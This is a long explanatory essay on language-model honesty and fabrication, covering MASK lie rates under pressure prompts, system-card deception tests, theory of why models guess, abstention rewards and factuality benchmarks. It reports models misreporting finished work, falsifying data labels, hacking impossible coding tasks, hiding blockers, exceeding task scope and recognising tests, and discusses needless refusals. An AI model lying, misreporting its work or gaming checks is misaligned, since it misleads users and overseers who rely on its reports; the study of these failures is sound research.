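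Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which come in several sizes, allow a cleaner comparison because they share a developer and a generation.

| Parameters | Accuracy | Honest | Lied | Lies as a share of clear statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.8% | 15.9% | 15.4% | 49% |
| 3 billion | 46.8% | 30.7% | 33.8% | 52% |
| 14 billion | 64.4% | 26.5% | 47.7% | 64% |
| 72 billion | 66.0% | 23.2% | 49.2% | 68% |

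For the smallest model, some of the "lies" may be noise. Two unrelated answers to a yes-or-no question disagree half the time, which is about the model's rate in the table. The largest model contradicted itself in 68% of its clear statements, which is hard to explain as noise. More likely, it was better at following the pressure prompts. It knew more, so it had more beliefs to contradict, and nothing in its training stopped it from doing so.

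So greater capability did not bring greater honesty in early 2025, though the evidence that it reduced honesty is weaker. Later scores suggest that developers can change this. On the leaderboard's 500 private examples, Scale Labs gives Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning on an honesty score of 95.3%, statistically tied for first place. The larger Claude Opus 4 scored 87.9%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, from about the same time, scored 55.9%, and Mistral Medium 3 scored 42.6%. Reasoning seems to help in at least one case, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with it and 72.3% without.

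Evasion still raises these figures. Scale Labs put the share of evasive or no-belief responses at roughly 25–35% across models, so a score of 95% could mean that the model was openly honest in 60–70% of examples. Llama 3.1 405B fell from 72% in the original results to 61% on the leaderboard, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 moved by about a point or less. This drop is too large to attribute to chance, and it may reflect a difference in how the two teams ran this open-weight model, or in the examples.

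All of these scores already appeared in the version of Scale AI's *MASK* leaderboard last updated on 19 September 2025, and they describe models that are now several generations old. The main evidence on newer models comes from their developers.

### Honesty tests in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, covers factual errors and deception in separate sections. To measure factual errors, OpenAI reran ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a mistake, and found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

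Two main tests measured deception. The first gave the model coding tasks and counted misleading final reports, such as a claim to have finished or checked something when it had not. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misleading reports was four times GPT-6 Astra's. The second set a task that needed web search while the search tool was unavailable, and counted the responses that didn't mention the missing tool. GPT-5.6 Sol failed this test ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

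These ratios don't show the absolute rates. A fourfold improvement could be a drop from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%. The tests also don't measure everyday rates, because OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to produce dishonest reports, and it left out the standard instructions that discourage such behaviour in its own products.

Neither test asks the model neutrally what it believes, so both score a model that has lost track of whether it ran a check the same as one with a record of the failure in its context. With the broken search tool, the conversation contains evidence of the failure, so the model has little excuse for not knowing about it. But it may only have left the failure out of its answer, which MASK would not count as a lie.

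OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model and had another model flag misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra received minor flags on 13.6% of tasks, against 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer flags for deception and concealed uncertainty. Minor flags typically concern exaggerated confidence or success, but they also cover other misbehaviour, so 13.6% isn't a rate of dishonesty. The test is still useful because its tasks resemble real work.

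Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for strategic deception, found a much larger change. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims to a human. But at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in about half of all samples. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates are little evidence about the model's alignment either way. The same problem could affect MASK, whose prompts avoid placeholder names such as "ABC Company" partly so that they don't look like tests.

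Anthropic instead divides honesty into truthfulness, calibration and non-deception, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Truthfulness means asserting only what the model believes, and non-deception also rules out creating false impressions through framing. That would cover both the coding assistant with the skipped tests and the guess stated as fact. The summary reports that Mythos Preview did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every honesty measure.

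In agentic coding, where a model uses tools to work through a task, Mythos Preview scored 10.0 out of 10 for honesty when it had a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), according to *Section 4a* of the same summary. It still "hacked" a result on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when instructed not to. Cheating on a task is different from misreporting it, so a perfect honesty score is weak evidence that a model won't cheat.

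These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the two developers. OpenAI published ratios between its own models, on tasks chosen to cause trouble and run without the usual instructions. Anthropic's 10.0 is a rating on a scale with a ceiling, and its model was given instructions. Each set of results can show whether a developer's newer model did better than its older one on that developer's test. Comparing Claude with GPT requires giving both the same prompts under the same conditions, as MASK does.

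### GPT-6.1 Astra

A developer's newer model can also do worse than the one before it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One concerned staying within the authorised scope of a task and the other reporting the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

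*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks without human help. The report also described the model's attempts to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Within weeks, a single company's models can therefore become more capable while reporting their work less honestly.

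The public accounts give no rates, so how much worse is unknown. By definition, a misreport is a lie only if the model had a correct record of its actions when it made the report, and the accounts don't establish that it did.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. According to OpenAI's list of main findings, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". The New Stack reported in a headline that the model was twice as likely to hide coding failures, but *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) points out that the headline doesn't name the comparison model.

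OpenAI released one of these two models and withheld the other, although both had regressed somewhat in reporting. Released models are a filtered sample, so a series of good system cards partly reflects what the developer chose not to release. Anyone who checked GPT-6 Astra's reports in September and found them reliable would need to check again after moving to GPT-6.2.

### The objection that models have no beliefs

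Distinguishing honesty from accuracy assumes that a model has beliefs it can report truthfully or not. A sceptic can reply that a language model only computes probabilities for the next token, and that a neutral question and a request for a sales pitch make different continuations likely. On this view, calling the first continuation a belief and the second a lie mistakenly treats two outputs of one program as if a person had produced them.

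Ren and colleagues accept that it is unsettled whether models have beliefs, and they define "belief" modestly for MASK. It is an answer that a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, and that fits its answers to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France will name Paris when asked, and will give directions to Paris if a traveller asks the way to the capital. This definition does not require consciousness or inner conviction. Repeated sampling is one way to check whether a model's answers are stable.

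Some evidence supports this approach. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, as one would expect if they hold more settled information. Ren and colleagues also cite research that found internal representations of facts about the world in models, including one trained on the board game Othello that kept track of the state of the board.

MASK also asked GPT-4o, after its responses to the pressure prompts, whether it had been truthful. GPT-4o's replies agreed with MASK's verdict in 83.6% of the clear cases. A model that confessed every time would have agreed in about 67% of them, because about 67% of GPT-4o's clear statements were lies. The result is better than that baseline, but it covers only one model, and the prompt may have influenced the confessions.

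The reply doesn't prove that the neutral answer has any special standing, because "You are a helpful assistant" is also a role. A model might give stable answers as an assistant and different, equally stable answers as a salesman. By convention, MASK treats the assistant's answers as the model's beliefs. I think this convention is sensible because people usually consult a model as an assistant.

Consistency doesn't establish intent to mislead either. Ren and colleagues built that intent into their scenarios and did not test for it separately. Consistency also doesn't show that the true answer the model would have given elsewhere played any part in producing the false one. The pressure prompt may just have made the false sentence more likely.

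Ren and colleagues shifted the internal activity of two Llama 2 models towards the pattern that honest instructions produce, and honesty scores rose by 6.6% in the smaller model and 13.1% in the larger. Telling the models to be honest raised the scores by 12.2% in the smaller model and 8.8% in the larger. Something inside the models evidently affects whether their statements match the answers they give when asked neutrally, but it could be a general tendency to follow a certain style of instruction.

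Whether a chatbot has beliefs makes little difference to the car buyer. If it describes the accident when asked neutrally but denies it during a sale, it is unreliable either way. The question matters more for predicting what a model will do next. A model that misleads people on purpose might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, while one that merely follows the pressure in its prompt should behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching. MASK can't distinguish between these two kinds of model.

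## Why models fabricate, and why some do it more than others

A prompt can pressure a model into contradicting what it represents as true, but the three chatbots that invented meanings for PGGB were under no such pressure and could have replied "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, who ran that small test, give two reasons for the guessing. Pretraining produces a model that will make some factual errors even if its training text contains no falsehoods. Developers then compare models using tests on which a guess can raise the score but not lower it.

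### Generating and classifying

The first part rests on a theorem. It divides all the plausible responses in some domain, such as statements of people's birthdays, into valid responses and errors, with "I don't know" counted as valid. It assumes that the training text contains only valid responses. The error rate, err, is the proportion of all the pretrained model's responses, including abstentions, that are errors.

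Now give the model an easier-looking job, which is to judge responses instead of writing them. Half the responses it sees come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every response. The rule is to accept a response if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of responses the model misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and |V| is the number of valid responses, then:

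err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

A model can misjudge in two ways, and each implies errors in its own writing. One is accepting an error. The model does this only if it gives the error a probability above 1/|E|, while each error appears in the judging task with probability 1/(2|E|). Each error it accepts therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate in its writing as to its misjudgment rate.

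It may instead reject valid responses because it gave them low probabilities. If such responses make up 20% of ordinary text, they make up 10% of the judging task. In a well-calibrated model, low-probability responses also make up about 20% of the output. Valid responses can account for only a little of that 20%, since there are few of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors, so a misjudgment rate of 10% again implies an error rate of nearly 20%.

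The two correction terms are usually small. The first, |V|/|E|, is tiny when there are many more wrong responses than valid ones. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), so the term is about 0.5%. The second, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of ordinary text and the share of the model's own output that fall above the probability threshold. Pretraining tends to shrink this difference. If a model gave its high-probability responses too much weight overall, scaling them all down would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such corrections. With a misjudgment rate of 15% and a δ of 2%, the model's error rate on the birthday question is at least 2 × 15 − 0.5 − 2 = 27.5%.

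OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the paper mentions two models that never make an error. One always replies "I don't know", and the other only recites random passages from error-free training text. The theorem allows for both, because their output is so unlike ordinary text that δ is large and the floor disappears. For the same reason, neither is the kind of model that pretraining is meant to produce.

### Facts that appear once

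Models can judge responses more easily on some subjects than on others. A model can learn spelling patterns from examples and apply them to new words. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the right date from the other 364.

For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a more specific result. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once (singletons) indicates how many are missing from it altogether. The errors don't have to fall on the singletons, since the model may well have memorised those.

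The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of past observations that occurred only once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a large body of text are about people whose birthdays it mentions only once, then about a fifth of new birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays it never mentions. A calibrated model gives dates for those people as often as ordinary text does, and nearly all of those dates are wrong.

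With sr for the singleton rate and N for the number of training examples, the full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, so a birthday that appears ten times counts ten times in the denominator. The third term accounts for chance in which facts the text includes. If we ignore δ, a singleton rate of 20% and a million examples give a third term of about 12 points and a floor of about 8%. With 100 million examples, the term falls to about 1.5 points and the floor rises to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model can come close to this floor, so a much higher floor is not possible in general.

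Country capitals are different because each appears many times in the training data. Their singleton rate is practically zero, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong. An obscure person's birthday may appear once, in an obituary, or never. When OpenAI's researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong, since his birthday is in the autumn.

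Facts that appear only once in the training data, called singletons, don't account for all of a model's errors. Books and articles are mentioned on personal websites, in reference lists and in announcements, so few of them should be singletons, yet models are notorious for inventing references. GPT-4o, a DeepSeek model and a Llama model each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year for Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors may come from how neural networks store information, since a simple database of titles would do better.

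Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in the training data. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is well below the singleton rate, but it is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

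They also made models miscalibrated on purpose. In T5-Small, a small language model from Google, repeating 5% of the training examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%, apparently because the model concentrated on facts it had learned well. Late repetition made two GPT-2 models worse, but early repetition cut their false statements by 8–10%. These results support the link between calibration and fabrication, though only in models far smaller than current chatbots. Repetition could also make a model bring up the repeated facts where they don't belong.

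### Why guessing pays

Later training can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, so errors from pretraining need not persist. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage abstaining because they measure plain accuracy, which doesn't penalize wrong answers. A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being correct, while "I don't know" has no chance of scoring. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

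"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer with factual errors earns 5 or 6. Adding a separate hallucination test doesn't help much if developers choose their models by scores on benchmarks like these.

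Penalties for wrong answers change the calculation, as they did when applied to the AA-Omniscience results. With a penalty of L, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the probability of being correct is above L/(1 + L). The last two columns give the expected score from answering; abstaining scores zero.

| Penalty L | Answer only if more than | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
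|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% sure | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% sure | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A test can create the same incentive by giving partial credit for abstentions. Giving 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer leads to the same decisions as a three-point penalty for wrong answers.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Since no single penalty suits every use, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which put the scoring rule in the question. With a penalty of one, the prompt would include the rule that a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. With no penalty, the instruction would be to make its best guess. They want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules because developers already compete on those benchmarks.

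They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stating a rule equivalent to a penalty of one for each wrong answer raised GPT-5's net score from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. All four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of three and nine, they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Open rubrics also change which improvements look worthwhile. One method has a model abstain when two of its answers disagree. This lowered all four models' accuracy on the ordinary test but raised their scores under every stated rule.

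Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could learn to follow a stated penalty and still guess freely when the prompt doesn't mention one. The three grades (right, wrong and abstained) also don't cover a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1987", which may be the most useful reply.

### Knowledge and willingness to guess

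Telling a model to guess lets us separate what it knows from how readily it answers. The table shows SimpleQA results under ordinary prompts, then accuracy when the prompt asked for a best guess. The wrong and abstained figures for the first four models were calculated from their published scores and may be off by a point.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
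| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 50% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 46% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% | 20% |

The last two models, both from OpenAI, could answer about the same number of questions correctly. When the prompt told both to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Under ordinary prompts, o4-mini was more accurate but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers, because it almost never abstained. A buyer who looked only at accuracy under ordinary prompts would have picked o4-mini, which was wrong 77% of the time.

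Gemini 3 Pro's advantage over GPT-5 was mostly knowledge. It abstained even less and still made far fewer errors. Claude Opus 4.5 knew a little less than GPT-5 but also made fewer errors, since it declined a third of the questions. Being told to guess raised its accuracy by nine points, which suggests that it would have got only about a quarter of the declined questions right. It was right on 55% of those it had chosen to answer. Claude was evidently declining the right sort of question, though it still answered many that it should have left alone. (Kalai and colleagues used default settings and did not equalise costs, so these figures don't rank the four developers.)

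How much a model knows depends partly on its training text and number of parameters, but larger models did not reliably guess less on AA-Omniscience.

### Rewarding abstention in training

A developer can change a model's willingness to guess by changing the rewards in reinforcement learning. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned r, which they varied. If a model is right with probability q, its expected reward for answering is 2q − 1, so it should answer when q is above (1 + r)/2.

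| Reward r for "I don't know" | Answer only if more than | Granite (2 billion parameters): right / wrong / abstained | Qwen (4 billion parameters): right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% sure | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% sure | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% sure | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% sure | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, both models did what the formula recommends. It recommends answering every question, because each had four options and even a blind guess was 25% likely to be right. When the reward was 0.3, Granite never answered, while Qwen still answered most questions. The test had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few points are meaningless, but these gaps are much larger.

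Qwen also gave fewer correct answers after this training. Before it, with "I don't know" as an option, Qwen got 65% right and 27% wrong. Training with a reward of 0.3 lowered both figures by 17 points, so its net score (right minus wrong) did not change. The result is much better than before if wrong answers carry a penalty of three, but much worse if only accuracy counts. The reward seems to have made Qwen more cautious without making it better at recognising which of its answers were wrong.

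*KARL* (2026) explains how training with fixed rewards can get stuck. The usual method draws several responses to each question and reinforces the ones that score better than the rest. If a model abstains every time, all its responses score the same, so none is reinforced and the model stops learning. Granite's total abstention looks like a case of this, although Jha and colleagues say only that the model is highly sensitive to the reward.

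On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite had the opposite trouble and never abstained after training. It had originally abstained on 0.03% of problems. With eight samples per problem, "I don't know" would have come up for roughly one problem in 400, so training almost never had an abstention to reward. Accuracy still rose from 46% to 66%. When Jha and colleagues fine-tuned Granite before this training on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know", the trained model abstained on 39% of the problems and got 26% wrong, but its accuracy was only 35%.

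Some newer methods adjust the reward for abstaining to each question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) deals with models that search for information. It estimates the model's chance p of answering each training question correctly, then sets the basic reward for abstaining at 1 − p. Abstaining therefore earns 0.1 on a question the model would get right nine times in ten, and 0.9 on one it would get right only once in ten. The method also lowers the reward if the model begins to abstain too often.

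Others let the user decide how confident a model must be before it answers. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method in which the user states a risk level t between 0 and 1, and abstaining earns 2t − 1. Under Jha and colleagues' scoring, answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above t. This in effect builds an open rubric into training.

These experiments show that rewards can make models with similar knowledge differ widely in how often they decline to answer. We can't tell from them which rewards were used to train ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

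### Reasoning effort

There is less evidence on reasoning effort. More reasoning might help a model check a partly learned fact against others from its training, but it can't recover a birthday that was never in the training text. On the current AA-Omniscience questions, increasing Claude Fable 5.2's effort from high to maximum raised accuracy by two points and changed the share of wrong answers by about one point, which could be rounding. According to *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), neither bigger models nor longer reasoning has reliably fixed the failure to abstain in large evaluations.

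Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to stop. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a special token that the model can output at any point in its reasoning to end the response and hand the question to a fallback, such as a refusal. The model therefore doesn't have to finish a derivation that is going nowhere before saying that it has no answer. A larger reward for using the token makes the model quit more often.

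### Circuits for answering and abstaining

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found patterns of activity inside a model that track whether it recognises the person or thing in a question. Strengthening the "known" pattern made the model invent details about unknown entities, and strengthening the "unknown" pattern made it refuse questions about familiar ones. The patterns were identified in a base model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so later training apparently reused a way of recognising entities that the model already had.

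Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A circuit that produces "I don't have enough information" is on by default. When a question mentions a familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" signal suppresses the circuit and the model answers. With the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, the circuit stays on and the model declines. When the researchers artificially switched on the "known answer" signal, the model answered fairly consistently that Batkin plays chess.

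The same thing can happen without interference when Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiarity signal can still suppress the refusal, and the model then makes up a plausible answer. This suggests that fabrication is more likely on half-familiar subjects than on completely unfamiliar ones.

Nguyen and colleagues examined ten open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each question, they took the score of the most likely first token of an answer and subtracted the score of the most likely first token of an abstention. A positive result means the model leans towards answering. The sign matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

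The difference was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it distinguished them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore carried information about whether a question could be answered. Even so, they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the larger Qwen model to 41% for the smaller Gemma model.

A small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components, controlled whether the model answered or abstained. Components that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, and those that promote abstaining act later and often fail to counteract them. Amplifying the answering components strongly enough almost eliminated needless abstentions. Amplifying the abstaining components lowered the rate of answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but even amplifying them by a factor of 1,000 did not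 bring the rate close to zero.

The models made poor use of the information they had. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the activity of these components and decide whether to answer. The network chose correctly 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models did on their own, and cut needless abstentions from 32% to 13%.

In Claude, refusal appears to be the default and recognition overrides it, whereas in these ten models a tendency to answer builds up first. The difference may come from how the models were trained or how they were studied. In both cases, fabrication can result from competition between two signals as well as from a gap in knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, so their circuit doesn't explain wrong answers to answerable ones.

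*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they can produce the right one under another prompt. Small changes of setting, such as presenting the user as a child with a school project, were enough to cause this. More knowledge would not prevent these errors, and neither would a rule that the model abstain when unsure.

### Objections

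The theorems describe an idealised case in which the training text has no errors, each arbitrary fact has one right answer that nothing else hints at, and the model is calibrated. Kalai and colleagues say that false statements in real training text would probably make matters worse. Hints about the right answers could help. *Innovation* (2026) examines an earlier version of the bound and shows that it relies on unseen statements all being about equally likely to be true. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that can infer a person's likely nationality from their name.

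A more serious objection is that nobody uses a bare pretrained model as a chatbot. Later training can make a model abstain far more often than ordinary text does, which increases δ and removes the floor. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that a finished model ought to be poorly calibrated in their sense. Their result therefore explains why pretraining leaves a tendency to fabricate for later training to correct, but it doesn't mean that fabrication is inevitable.

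The theorem and *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) use "calibration" differently, so their claims only appear to conflict. Hu and colleagues argue that confident fabrication and needless refusal are both forms of miscalibration, meaning that a model's confidence doesn't match how often it is right. The theorem concerns whether a model's output matches ordinary text. A model can match ordinary text well and still have poorly calibrated confidence. Even well-calibrated confidence doesn't make a model accurate, since a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

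The incentive argument is plausible but harder to prove. Most of the benchmarks reward guessing, and rewards change how small models behave, but the claim that today's chatbots guess because developers pursued benchmark scores is an inference. Google competes on the same leaderboards as other developers, yet its Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4% on AA-Omniscience, so a developer can evidently resist the incentive.

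Neither part of the argument predicts how finished products will rank. Predicting this would require knowing the singleton rate of each model's training text, which developers don't publish, and the confidence at which each model abstains, which depends on later training. For example, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini come from the same company and know about the same amount, but one gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as the other, a difference the theorem doesn't predict.

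## How error rates change with the task

When answering hard factual questions from memory, OpenAI's o3 got 57% right and the smaller GPT-5 mini got 16%. When working from a supplied document, o3 gave an acceptable response only 36% of the time and GPT-5 mini did so 58% of the time, so no single error rate for either model would predict both results.

These figures come from FACTS, a set of four tests that Google DeepMind (2025) launched in December 2025 with Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. In each test, the model must get its answer from a different source.

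### Memory, search, documents and images

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes four tests. The memory test has 2,104 short questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models had probably seen them all in training. The search test has 1,884 questions that usually take several steps to answer, and every model uses the same search engine. In the document test, the model writes a long response using only a supplied text of up to 32,000 tokens. The image test has about 1,500 questions on pictures.

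Each test defines failure differently. In the memory and search tests, the grader compares a short answer with the correct one and gives no credit for declining to answer. In the document test, a response fails if it contains a single unsupported claim or dodges the request. For example, "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean" fails as a summary of a detailed report, even if the report supports it. In the image test, a response must cover the essential facts and contradict nothing. One response described an alphabet mural in full but failed because it got the colour and position of the artist's name wrong.

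| Model | Memory | Search | Document | Images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% | 74.2% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% | 45.9% |

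Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had nearly the same average score, but GPT-5 scored 14 points higher when using search and 7 points lower when answering from memory. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than its predecessor on both of those tests, but worse at keeping its answers to what a given document says.

Comparing scores across columns is less informative, because Cheng and colleagues filtered each set of questions for difficulty differently. They kept a memory question only if five open-weight models had all failed it, and dropped any search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. A higher score on the search test therefore doesn't show how much search helped.

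The document scores are the least reliable. Two models grade this test. On a trial set, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human raters on 76% of responses and GPT-5 on 72%. A grader that accepted every response would have agreed on about 79%, since most of the responses were good. Cheng and colleagues chose these two models because they were better at catching the bad ones. The gap of less than a point between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro is not meaningful, but the gap between o3 and GPT-5 mini is probably too large for grading errors to explain.

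By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the document test with 76.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro led on search with 85.6% and on memory with 78.9%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Their developers have since replaced both models.

### Vectara's summaries

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, has ranked models since 2023 on how faithfully they summarise articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the original ranking, in which an automatic detector checked each summary against its article. By late 2025 the best models scored so similarly that the ranking could barely separate them.

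Vectara then replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are technically difficult. One easy article is a personal account of panic attacks, and a hard one explains how a processor's pins determine how it starts up. Hallucination rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and fast model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and ranked outside the top 25, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

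Vectara retested models from the old ranking, so the rise came from the change in the test. Error rates were higher for longer articles and for more complex ones. Vectara also changed the prompt slightly, so the new articles may not explain the whole increase.

The error rate here is the share of summaries that the detector flags, excluding articles the model declined to summarise. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, so even a true addition counts as an error. For example, a summary would be wrong to add that Paris is the capital of France if the article only mentions Paris. In such cases, better recall can reduce faithfulness, because a model that knows more has more to add. That may be one reason small models do well in this ranking, though Vectara did not test it.

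FACTS also measures faithfulness to a document, and Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the time on it, more than twice its rate on Vectara's articles. At least part of the difference comes from the benchmarks' rules. Vectara limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length, which leaves fewer chances for mistakes. Its hallucination rate also doesn't penalise vague summaries, so the sentence about wind energy would probably pass.

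Vectara sells the detector that does the grading. Its own researchers found limitations in existing detectors, so they built another grader, FaithJudge, which uses human-labelled examples.

### Questions about things that do not exist

A question with a false premise tests a different skill, because the right response is to reject the question. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models about a metric that did not appear in a long document, a task where knowing more facts does not help. In results updated in August 2026, GPT-5.5 handled 98.1% of the 204 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 handled 81.4%, so Opus 4.8 failed about ten times as often.

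Models seem to handle questions about invented subjects better than questions about obscure real ones. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but little known and others made up. Models abstained more often on the made-up ones and gave more false answers about the real ones. They suggest that an obscure work leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to encourage a guess, while an invented title leaves none. This fits the finding that a familiar name can suppress Claude's default refusal. A model that correctly rejects a fictional mountain may therefore still invent the dimensions of a real painting.

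### What search fixes

Each conversation in Fan and colleagues' main test opens with one of 950 questions on law, research, medical guidelines or coding. A second model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. The tested model is prompted to cite a source for its factual claims.

For every subject except coding, a judging program picks five claims from each answer, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if the source doesn't exist exactly as cited or doesn't fully support what the model wrote. For example, a claim fails if it cites a court case with the wrong year. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. In coding, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package, import or function call.

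| Failure rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
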